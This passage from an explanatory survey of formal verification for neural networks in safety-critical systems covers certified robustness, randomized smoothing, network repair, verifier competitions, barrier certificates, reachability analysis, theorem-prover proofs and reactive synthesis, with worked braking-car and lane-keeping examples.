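| Intervals only | 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% |
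| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| SortNet (a special architecture) | 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |

The "about 0%" for the teachers comes from only ten pictures each, and the verifier could not settle any of them within 1,000 seconds. At the smaller radius, a strong set of attacks failed on 72% of the test pictures, so the teachers may well be robust on most of those, but nobody can prove it. AD-CERT sacrifices nine and a half points of ordinary accuracy compared with its teacher to get proofs for 65% of the pictures. At the larger radius, it sacrifices almost 20 points.

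The wider MTL-IBP network has a milder version of the same problem. It is more accurate than the narrower network but has a lower certified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on 14.3% of its test images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the narrower network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%, so the wider network could be more robust.

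Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Training with intervals alone certifies 35.3%, and the newer methods in the table that use ordinary ReLU networks add about half a point. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the leading methods under equal conditions and found that much of the advantage claimed for recent ones disappears once the older ones are properly tuned. It also found that certified networks share many of their mistakes, which limits how much safer a detector would become by running two of them side by side.

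### Randomized smoothing

Verifiers need access to a network's parameters, and their work grows quickly with its size. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Given any classifier f, one defines a second classifier g. For a picture x, g returns the label that f gives most often when random noise is added to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f gives this label with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives the same label for every picture within a distance

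R = σ · z(p)

of x. Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Moving the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The move does the most damage if all of f's wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. If a noisy copy falls on the near side of that boundary with probability p, the boundary is σ · z(p) from the centre of the cloud. The original label keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary.

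The exact value of p is unknown, so we estimate it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and f reports an obstacle in 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies. Then p is at least 0.989 with 99.9% confidence, and using this lower bound gives a z(p) of 2.29 and an R of 0.57. Changing each of n pixel values by ε moves a picture by ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 0.57 therefore covers a change of about 2.6/255 in every value. For the braking car's pictures, which have 1.8 million values, it covers about 0.1/255, although a detector for large pictures may tolerate more noise and so allow a larger σ.

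The certificate is probabilistic because the random sample may be unrepresentative by chance. At a confidence of 99.9%, a car that certified each of its 72,000 pictures an hour could issue up to 72 invalid certificates an hour on average. It would also have to run the detector two million times a second. The certificate applies only to g, so a car that saves time by running f once on the clean picture has no guarantee. However, smoothing does offer a certificate for networks far too large for any verifier, with no assumptions about how they work inside.

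### Architectures that satisfy a constraint for any parameters

Some properties can be built into the network. SortNet, the special architecture in the table above, limits its layers so that no score can change by more than the largest change in any input value, whatever its parameters. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the top score's lead shrinks by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, a lead of more than 0.063 therefore proves robustness for that input, and checking it takes one pass through the network and one subtraction. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But at 2/255, SortNet certifies only 56.9%, eight points less than AD-CERT.

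The architecture guarantees that the scores change slowly as the input changes, but training still has to give the top score a large lead over the others. Developers usually train for a larger radius than they need to certify. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes networks for handwritten characters trained at a radius of 0.4 and certified at 0.3.

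Monotonicity is even easier to guarantee. If no weight in a network is negative and its activation functions never decrease, then raising an input can't lower any later value. To ensure that a brake controller never brakes less for a nearer obstacle, a developer can feed it the negative of the distance and forbid negative weights on every path from that input to the output. However, a ReLU network of this kind can compute only convex functions. Its braking force can rise faster and faster as the obstacle gets nearer, but it can't level off at the brakes' maximum unless the developer adds a cap or uses a different activation function.

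For many other constraints, a fixed final step can replace a forbidden output with a permitted one. A brake controller could output

b = max(b_network, v² / (2(d − 5)))

for distances above 5 metres. At 20 metres per second and 40 metres, b is then at least 5.7 for any parameters, and no λ has to be chosen. Engineers could force the "clear of conflict" advisory in part of ACAS Xu's input space in the same way. In these cases, a line of conventional code supplies the guarantee, and the network decides only what the requirement leaves open. The same trick can't rescue the braking car's detector, because a final step that corrects missed obstacles would need to know where the obstacles are.

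### Testing a logical architecture by hand

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, makes a far broader claim. It is that any logical theory with finitely many connectives and axioms can be turned into a network for which violating the logic is mathematically impossible. The translation uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how operations compose. Each connective becomes a layer, and each law of the logic becomes a condition on the parameters. For true-or-false logic the layers are

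x AND y = s(β(x + y − 1.5))

x OR y = s(β(x + y − 0.5))

NOT x = s(β(1 − 2x))

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply it does so.

The claim can be tested with a pocket calculator. One of Nye's own examples is the law

A AND (B OR C) = (A AND B) OR (A AND C)

If A, B and C are all 0 or 1 and β = 10, the two sides differ by less than 0.01 in each of the eight cases. This agrees with Nye's theorem, which says that the error on such inputs approaches zero as β grows. But a network that looks at pictures usually produces values in between. With A = 1 and B = C = 0.4, the results are:

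| β | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 20, one side is true and the other is false. Nye recommends a high β for safety-critical use, but here a high β makes the violation worse. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to inputs of exactly 0 or 1, and even for those the guarantee is exact only in the limit.

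Nye does require the parameters to satisfy the laws of logic, and proposes a training algorithm that keeps them there to within a tolerance. Satisfying the laws then depends on training again, and the paper reports no experiments. It also leaves the step from raw data to truth values for future work, and for the braking car that step is the whole difficulty. Satisfying the laws of logic also doesn't guarantee that a network meets its specification, since a network that computes "never brake" obeys all of them.

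### Repairing a trained network

If a verifier rejects a network, developers can try to repair it with a counterexample loop instead of starting again. In SpecRepair, a tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, a general-purpose optimiser searches for the worst violations, and training then continues with a penalty for each counterexample. If a counterexample remains, the tool doubles the penalty for it and trains again, which deals with the problem of choosing λ. When the optimiser finds no more violations, a verifier checks the result, usually only once.

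With a limit of three hours per case, SpecRepair produced verified networks in 28 of the 36 ACAS Xu cases. The original training data aren't public, so Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured side effects by comparing each repaired network with the original. The two chose the same advisory for 99.5% of inputs in the median case. A competing tool, nRepair, succeeded in 29 cases, but its networks agreed with the originals on only 87.6% of inputs.

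Repairs reduce accuracy more in image classifiers. In the digit experiments, each of the 100 cases asked for robustness around a single picture. SpecRepair succeeded every time, but the median accuracy fell from 97.8% to 96.0%. Guaranteeing robustness around one picture therefore added about 180 mistakes on the standard test set of 10,000 digits. Repairing ten pictures at once brought the accuracy down to 93.1%. On CIFAR-10, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 cases, but the side effects are unclear because the paper reports an accuracy of 58.6% before repair and 69.6% after.

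Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, avoid the verifier and settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Their tool samples the region where violations occur. It then either retrains the network to treat each bad input like the nearest good one, or finds the neurons that behave most differently on good and bad inputs and adjusts only those. If a share q of the samples was good before the repair, the repair fixes a share u of the bad ones and breaks a share v of the good ones, then the share that is good afterwards is

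q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

Suppose q is 90% and the tool fixes 95% of the bad samples. If it also breaks 2% of the good ones, 97.7% of samples are good after the repair. If it breaks 12%, only 88.7% are good, which is fewer than before. Even at 97.7%, the network violates its specification on 2.3% of samples, so a verifier would reject it.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The best evidence comes from the annual VNN-COMP competition, in which the organisers run all the tools on rented hardware of equal cost. In July 2026, 13 tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit, usually a few minutes or less. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The participants had proposed and voted for these problems, so the success rate doesn't carry over to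 networks in general.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, more than twice as many as the detectors in the braking example. But it appears in only 18 problems, some of which let just a single pixel change. Other networks in the competition, with up to 68 million parameters, combine a picture generator, like the one that replaced the camera in the simplified braking car, with a network that estimates the distance from the picture. These have only five inputs, so the region a verifier has to cover has five dimensions instead of thousands.

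Vision transformers are at the other extreme. They use the architecture behind today's language models, which contains operations that are much harder to bound than ReLU. The ones in the competition are deliberately shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and the properties allow a change of 1/255. The benchmark closest to the braking car's task uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, with a much smaller core and pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires the detector to keep finding the object with at least one of its boxes when the picture changes slightly.

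Training affects how easily a network can be verified as much as architecture does. The MTL-IBP networks described above have seven layers and were trained to be easy to verify, but α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 5% of 60,000 verification problems on them and similar networks within 1,000 seconds each. Verification problems on the much smaller ACAS Xu networks once took up to several days, and some runs never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of these problems.

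### Can the proofs be trusted?

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect, a category that includes claiming a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. One tool, an early prototype, gave 955 incorrect answers, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers recorded no errors for the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

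Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. A clean record is therefore limited evidence that a verifier's proofs are correct, and two of the benchmarks consist of problems made to test the verifiers. One encodes logical puzzles whose answers the designers know, and the other contains counterexamples placed where the usual attacks are unlikely to find them.

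Arithmetic causes subtler errors. Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A network that satisfies a property in the proof may therefore violate it on the car's computer. The competition's earlier rules added to the problem by accepting counterexamples that met the constraints only approximately. Suppose the requirement is y ≥ 0.1 and the smallest possible value of y is 0.10003. A proof that the network meets the requirement would be correct, but rules that tolerate an error of 0.0001 would also accept the input that produces 0.10003 as a counterexample.

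Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right.

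A better safeguard against bugs is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For the requirement y ≥ 0.1 in the earlier example, the proof would consist of the split at x₁ = 0.5 and two short interval calculations. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how the verifier Marabou similarly records a tree of case distinctions, such as whether a given neuron is on or off. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the proofs use a lot of memory, and Marabou has to turn off some of its optimisations to produce them.

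Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network instead. A tool merges neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval that covers the resulting error. The full proof shows that the small network has the property and that its possible outputs include everything the original can produce. They had not yet evaluated the idea. VNN-COMP doesn't require checkable proofs and lists them as a long-term goal.

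Researchers can also verify the program that does the training. In 2017, Selsam, Liang and Dill used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a machine learning system called Certigrad computes gradients that are correct on average. Gradients determine how training adjusts each parameter. The proof, too, treats the numbers as real numbers. It rules out a class of bugs that are hard to notice, because a network trained with slightly wrong gradients often still learns something.

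But the theorem is about the training procedure, and it holds for any data and any loss. If every picture in the data set is labeled "no obstacle", a correct training program will produce a detector that never reports an obstacle. A proof about the finished network doesn't depend on the training code, since the verifier examines only the trained parameters.

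## What do formal methods for cyber-physical systems contribute?

The braking car's safety depends on the whole closed loop, and engineers were studying such loops long before they contained neural networks. They model the software and the physics together and prove that no possible run of the combined system reaches a dangerous state. Researchers have since extended three of their methods to neural controllers: certificates, reachability analysis and theorem proving.

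### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system mixes discrete switching with continuous motion. Its standard model, the hybrid automaton, has a finite number of modes, differential equations for each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. The braking car has one mode each for no braking, light braking and maximum braking. Within a mode, the distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed v falls at a constant rate a. When the controller's warning index crosses a threshold, the car switches to another mode and the deceleration a changes abruptly.

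A proof has to cover the trajectories from every permitted starting state, and there are infinitely many of them. Engineers therefore ask whether any trajectory leads from a permitted starting state to a state with d ≤ 5, which is called a reachability question.

No algorithm can decide reachability (whether a system can enter a given state) for all hybrid systems, even very simple ones. In a timed automaton, the only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) proved in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the software can pause, makes reachability undecidable. Every variable still changes at a constant rate between switches, so the difficulty comes from the switching and not from complicated physics.

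Mitra explains the proof for a related class of models in *Reachability analysis*. It uses a two-counter machine, a simple computer whose memory holds only two whole numbers but which can carry out any computation. A hybrid automaton can imitate this machine by storing the counters in continuous variables, so that the automaton reaches a certain state exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also determine whether any given program halts, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

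In practice, every tool has some limitation. It may analyse only a fixed period of time, sometimes return no answer, or need a person to supply part of the proof.

### A proof for a controller with a bounded error

A simple case shows what a proof about a closed loop looks like. Let x be a car's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, and let u be the sideways speed that the controller commands, in metres per second. The controller acts every tenth of a second, so one step later the distance is

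x′ = x + 0.1u

The command u = −x steers the car back towards the middle. Suppose a neural network imitates this rule with an error e, so that u = −x + e. Then

x′ = 0.9x + 0.1e

If |x| ≤ 2 and |e| ≤ 2, then |x′| is at most 1.8 + 0.1·2 = 2. A car within 2 metres of the middle is therefore still within 2 metres one step later. The same calculation applies to every later step, which proves the car safe for a drive of any length. A set that the system can never leave, such as |x| ≤ 2, is called an invariant.

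The condition |e| ≤ 2 is an input-output constraint on the network, requiring its output to lie within 2 of −x for every x between −2 and 2. A network verifier can check this without a model of the car. The constraint is stricter than necessary. In the middle of the lane, an error of 20 would still leave the car within 2 metres of the centre. At x = 2, any error above 2 takes the car out of the set, but the network could steer inwards far too hard and still keep the car inside.

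Not every set is an invariant. For example, an error of 2 can take the car from inside |x| ≤ 1 to 1.1 metres in one step. Finding an invariant is easy with a single variable, but with six or twelve variables and nonlinear physics it is usually the hardest part of the proof.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant by means of a function B. If f(x) is the state that follows x, the function has to meet three conditions:

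- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts in a state where B is zero or negative and can never reach a state where B is positive. In the lane example, B(x) = x² − 4 works if the car starts within 2 metres of the middle and every state further out counts as unsafe.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every trajectory, as a swinging pendulum loses energy until it hangs still. With a perfect controller in the lane example, V(x) = x² falls by 19% at every step. With a constant error of 1, the car can stay 1 metre from the middle forever. So the bound |e| ≤ 2 guarantees that the car stays in the set, but not that it returns to the middle.

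Engineers used to construct Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the energy of the physical system, or search for polynomial ones with algebraic methods. But some stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses a language model to propose certificates and an SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean to check them, cites a paper on one such system with two variables. Neural networks can represent many more functions than polynomials can.

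### Training a neural certificate

The counterexample-guided loop, CEGIS, can search for a certificate in the same way as for a program. Suppose the lane controller commands a sideways acceleration instead of a speed. The state now consists of the distance x and the sideways speed v, and the controller commands the acceleration −x − v. The learner first proposes

V = x² + v²

V changes at the rate 2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v². The verifier looks for a state away from the target in which V doesn't decrease, and finds x = 1, v = 0, where the car is a metre from the middle and momentarily not moving sideways. The learner adds this state to its examples and tries

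V = x² + xv + v²

This function changes at the rate −(x² + xv + v²), which is negative everywhere except at the target. The verifier finds no violation, so the loop ends with a proof that the car returns to the middle from any starting state.

In a neural certificate, V or B is a network. The learner samples states and trains the network with a loss that penalises violations of the conditions. An SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic constraints, then looks for a violation anywhere in the region. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* describes FOSSIL, a tool that works this way.

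The loop can also produce the controller. Many researchers look for a certificate that proves only that a suitable command exists in every state, so the controller must solve an optimisation problem to find that command while the system runs. Edwards and colleagues, who extended FOSSIL, instead train the controller and its certificate together. If the solver finds no violation, the proof applies to that particular controller.

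A neural certificate covers unlimited time, but it is hard to verify because its conditions combine the network with the system's dynamics, which are usually nonlinear. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, while general SMT solvers accept nonlinear ones but can handle only small networks. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, reviewed this work and found that proofs for unlimited time had not gone beyond about 30 neurons in settings similar to theirs. For continuous time, the verified controllers were linear, with a single layer. Some researchers had trained certificates without verifying them, so they had no proof.

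Newer methods adapt the verifier to neural barrier certificates. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU network is a valid barrier certificate, and claims the largest gains for systems with many variables. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the kind of bounds that the leading network verifiers compute. Rickard and colleagues derive a statistical guarantee from the training samples without using a solver. Their method is easier to scale, but the guarantee isn't a proof for every state. *Neural Proofs* (December 2025) still lists scalable solutions as an acute need.

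### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks safety without an invariant. A tool starts with all permitted starting states, computes a set that contains every state the system can be in one step later, and repeats this up to a time limit. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool encloses them in simpler shapes, such as boxes. These shapes also contain states that the system can't reach, and the next step starts from all of them.

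In the lane example, the excess can grow quickly. With a perfect controller, x′ = 0.9x, so a car that starts within 2 metres of the middle is within 0.7 metres after ten steps. Suppose the tool stores only ranges and does not track how u depends on x. Given that x and u both lie between −2 and 2, it computes that x′ lies between −2.2 and 2.2. The bound grows by 10% at every step, reaching 5.2 metres after ten steps and 235 metres after fifty, when the car is actually within about a centimetre of the middle.

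Interval bounds on a network lose information in the same way, and storing u as a formula in x again avoids the error. Another error, called wrapping, comes from the shape of the box. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. After eight such turns the square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box around the previous one after each turn ends with a box 16 times as wide as the square.

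*Closing the Loop* presents CLIPPER, a tool that reduces both errors. It writes later states as linear formulas in the starting state, so it tracks how the variables depend on each other over time. If the resulting sets are too large, it splits the range of either a state variable or a neuron's input and analyses the parts separately. Tools such as α,β-CROWN verify a network on its own in this way, and CLIPPER applies the same method to the network and the physics together.

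Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, who developed CLIPPER, compared it with other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for neural control systems. Four of the requirements were false. The table gives times in seconds on the other eight for CLIPPER and for CORA, the strongest of the older tools. A dash means that the tool did not prove the requirement.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (s) | CORA (s) |
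|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart on a spring (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – |
| Unicycle (a simple vehicle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, version 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Navigation, version 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – |

On the unicycle, an older tool of the same family as CLIPPER took 16,348 seconds (about four and a half hours). CORA is faster than CLIPPER on the unicycle and both navigation problems, probably because the reachable sets rotate as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER reports boxes, while CORA uses a more flexible shape that loses less precision when rotated. The number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. No tool in the comparison solved the four-variable docking problem, but CLIPPER computed the reachable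 sets of a 12-variable aeroplane model in 14.6 seconds.

These proofs apply to simplified physics. Following the competition's guidelines, the researchers replaced continuous motion with short steps during which every rate stays constant. Steps of 0.05 seconds increase the braking car's calculated stopping distance from 20 metres per second to 25.5 metres, when the true distance is 25. Overestimating the stopping distance is safe, but the same method would underestimate how far a car travels while accelerating towards an obstacle, which is dangerous.

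The proofs also cover at most 50 steps. Reachability tools rarely go beyond a few hundred. Teuber and colleagues point out that the safety of a cruise control system can't depend on the length of the trip. A tool can sometimes remove the time limit by showing that all states reachable after some number of steps lie inside the starting set. In the lane example, this is true after one step.

### Differential dynamic logic

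In theorem proving, a person supplies the main idea of the proof, often an invariant, and a program checks every step. Platzer's differential dynamic logic is designed for hybrid systems. Its formulas contain small programs that can assign values, test conditions, choose freely between options, repeat, and let variables follow a differential equation. A safety requirement for the braking car might have the form

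start → [(controller; physics)*] d > 0

The asterisk means any number of repetitions, and the brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula is true only if a car that starts in a permitted state never reaches the obstacle, however long it drives.

The controller in such a proof is usually a control envelope, a rule that permits every safe command instead of choosing one. For example, a car approaching a stationary obstacle might have brakes that deliver up to 8 metres per second squared and a controller that chooses a command every half-second. Full braking is always permitted. A gentler command is permitted only if the car could still stop in time by braking fully from the next decision onwards. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 10 metres before the next decision and then needs 25 metres to stop, so it may coast if the gap exceeds 35 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, it has to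 brake at about 3.8 metres per second squared or more. The invariant is that full braking would still stop the car in time, which here means d > v²/16, where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed in metres per second.

Teuber and colleagues use an envelope to prove that a neural controller is safe. They first prove the envelope safe in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, or take an existing proof from the literature. A second tool then turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to the permitted commands. Finally, a network verifier checks that the network's command satisfies the formula in every state of the invariant, which doesn't require analysing the physics. If the check succeeds, the safety theorem for the envelope also applies to the network, for unlimited time and continuous motion.

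The formula contains terms such as v², which ordinary network verifiers can't process, and it combines many cases. The researchers therefore wrote a program that splits the problem into linear pieces, passes these to an existing verifier, and checks any counterexample against the exact formula. Their method needed about 19,000 queries for the main case study, where listing every combination of cases could have produced 39 trillion.

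The system in that case study advises aircraft to climb or descend, and is the vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu. It has one neural network for each previous advisory, each with six layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of these networks on a laptop processor, for intruders in level flight. They proved two of them safe, in 17 and 21 minutes. The other six were unsafe, and the program took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions with counterexamples, which numbered up to 49,428. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster, then to descend, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

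Even the two positive results are narrow. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", and when the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both networks. The same paper describes a controller for a Zeppelin in gusty wind that performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space. The dangerous wind combinations were unlikely, and the researchers found the problem only through verification.

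### Compositional proofs in several theorem provers

Teuber and colleagues combined their two proofs on paper. No program checked that the property proved for the network was exactly the one that the safety theorem assumed. An error could slip in if, for example, one proof measured distances in metres and the other used inputs rescaled for the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, close this gap with a specification language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the property ψ of the network once. Vehicle translates it into a loss for training, a query for the network verifier Marabou, and a file for a theorem prover. The whole proof then has the form

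ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

where N is the network, S the conventional software around it, W the physical world, and Φ the requirement on the whole system. Marabou proves the part before "and", and a person proves the rest in the theorem prover.

Their first example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 unit per step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, and adjusts the car's sideways velocity. Its specification is

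|N(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25

The number 1.25 is what remains of the car's 3-unit limit after allowing for wind and sensor error. With perfect readings, the command −2s₁ + s₀ cancels the car's position and drift, so its next position equals the latest change in the wind, which is at most 1. The sensor error enters once through s₀ and twice through s₁, which adds at most 0.75. If the network's output differs from −2s₁ + s₀ by less than 1.25, the car stays less than 3 units from the middle, and the next reading is again within 3.25. Daggitt and colleagues proved that this holds for unlimited time in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

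Their second example has continuous dynamics. A network with five inputs and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. The researchers assume that each dose passes its peak before the next one is due, so they only need to show that, at every dose, the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit. They used Marabou to prove that the network meets this condition, and about 1,200 lines of Rocq to prove that the condition makes the whole treatment safe. Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for a continuous system in a general-purpose theorem prover.

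The result covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave the drug would also satisfy it. Daggitt and colleagues trained the network on simulated data to show that the specification can be met, and the model treats the body as a single volume of blood. The result also depends on Marabou being correct, because Vehicle imports the network's property into the theorem provers as an assumption. Checkable proofs from the verifier would remove that weakness. Vehicle also can't yet use the nonlinear solver of Teuber and colleagues, so it can't handle the competition problems in the table above.

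Daggitt and colleagues criticise neural certificates because the central part of the safety argument is itself an opaque and unverified network. This criticism is fair where researchers skipped the verification, but if a sound solver has checked every condition, the proof is valid even though nobody can read the certificate. The advantage of an invariant such as d > v²/16 is that an engineer can understand it and adapt it when the brakes change.

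### Replacing the camera with a model

All these proofs assume a controller that receives the state of the system. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also defines the field's specifications for neural controllers as conditions on the states of a model of the physical process. As in ACAS Xu, the inputs are a few physical quantities, and the requirement uses the same quantities. A camera-based controller instead receives pixels, whose values depend on more than the state.

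In the lane example, a network that receives x has one error e for each x, which a verifier can bound. If the network receives a picture instead, e can vary at the same x with the light, the road surface and the other traffic. The verifier therefore needs a description of which pictures are possible at each x. If it allows every combination of pixels, it will almost certainly find one at x = 2 for which the network steers outwards, and the proof will fail.

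One remedy is to model the sensor with equations. In a simple camera model, a point Z metres ahead and X metres to the side appears at a distance proportional to X/Z from the centre of the picture. For a flat road with two white lines, the car's position and heading determine the picture in this model, so the verifier again has only a few variables. The proof assumes that the real scene contains nothing else that affects the network. Shadows, worn paint and a lorry that hides one of the lines violate this assumption.

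A generative image model can include more of this variety. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) uses one for a simplified braking car, in an approach called surrogate verification. The generator produces a picture g(d, z) from the distance d and random numbers z. The generator and the controller together form a single network with inputs d and z, so the methods for state-based controllers apply to it.

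The proof assumes that for every real picture taken at distance d, there is a permitted z for which the controller gives the same command on g(d, z) as on the real picture. The two pictures don't have to look identical. But a generator trained on photographs from dry days may have no z that corresponds to spray from a lorry. Allowing a wider range of z covers more real pictures, but it also adds unrealistic ones on which the controller may fail.

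Engineers can allow a margin for the difference between generated and real pictures. Suppose a verifier proves |e| ≤ 1.5 for all generated pictures in the lane example. The car still stays within 2 metres of the middle if, for each real picture, the network's command differs by at most 0.5 from its command on some generated picture for the same x. Testers can measure this difference on recorded drives, but they can't prove the limit for pictures that nobody has taken. Perception contracts bound the network's estimates directly, without the generator, but they also depend on samples.

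### Is perception a different problem?

One can regard verified AI as an extension of formal methods for cyber-physical systems. The proof still starts from a system, an environment and a specification, and the neural network is one more component whose behaviour is imperfectly known. *Neural Proofs* takes this view, describing AI modules as black boxes to be included in hybrid models alongside components that engineers know in full or in part. The older proofs also depend on limits that are measured rather than proved, such as a wind change of at most 1 unit per step or a sensor error of at most 0.25. On this view, a perception error is another disturbance to measure and bound.

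The argument for treating perception as a different problem is that its errors don't behave like wind. If the true limit on e in the lane example is 2.2 instead of 2, a car that starts within 2 metres of the middle still stays within 2.2, so a slightly wrong assumption only slightly weakens the guarantee. But if the network mistakes a repair seam 3.5 metres to the side for the middle of the lane, the error stays at 3.5 for as long as the seam continues, and the car drifts into the next lane. The detector in the braking car also has no small errors, because it either reports an obstacle or doesn't.

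Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that perception should produce an explicit description of the scene, because safety requirements refer to objects and their positions, not to pixels. Formal proofs would concentrate on the components that use this description, while perception itself would mainly be tested and monitored during operation. Perception should also report how uncertain its output is, under what conditions that output is reliable, and when it can't determine an answer. They consider this approach consistent with the verified AI programme, but they don't expect perception alone to remove the uncertainty in the scene description.

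The two views agree on the mathematics once e has a limit, but differ on whether anyone can justify such a limit for a camera. A limit of 3.5 would include the repair seam but prove only that the car stays within 3.5 metres of the middle, which is useless in a lane of that width. A limit of 2 would prove that the car stays closer, but only on roads without such seams, and no analysis of the network can determine which roads those are.

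## Can a policy be learned from a temporal-logic specification?

Most of the proofs above start from an existing controller. Reactive synthesis generates the controller from a temporal-logic formula and a list of the signals that the system receives and controls, or shows that none exists. Alonzo Church posed this problem for circuits in 1957, and it remains the classical model of correct-by-construction design. Reactive synthesis assumes a complete description of what the environment can do. If the environment is partly random and nobody knows the probabilities, an algorithm has to learn a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from experience, and the guarantees become much weaker.

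### Synthesis as a game

The theory treats synthesis as a game of unlimited length. At each step the environment picks the inputs and the system responds with outputs. The system wins if the resulting execution satisfies the formula, and a solution is a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

A strategy must satisfy the specification however the environment behaves, which is a stronger requirement than the existence of one execution that satisfies it. For example, the formula G (brake ↔ X obstacle), where X means "at the next step", requires the car to brake exactly one step before an obstacle appears. Many executions satisfy this formula, but no strategy can guarantee it, because the car would have to predict the environment's next move. Such a formula is called unrealizable. Engineers usually write requirements as "assumptions ⇒ guarantees", so that the strategy only has to meet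 the guarantees in environments that respect the assumptions.

Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1989 that the problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a formula of length n, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and a number with 309 digits for n = 10.

Engineers can avoid this worst case by restricting the formulas. In the fragment called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, they write rules about what may happen from one step to the next, plus a condition of the form

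(G F a₁ and … and G F aₘ) ⇒ (G F g₁ and … and G F gₙ)

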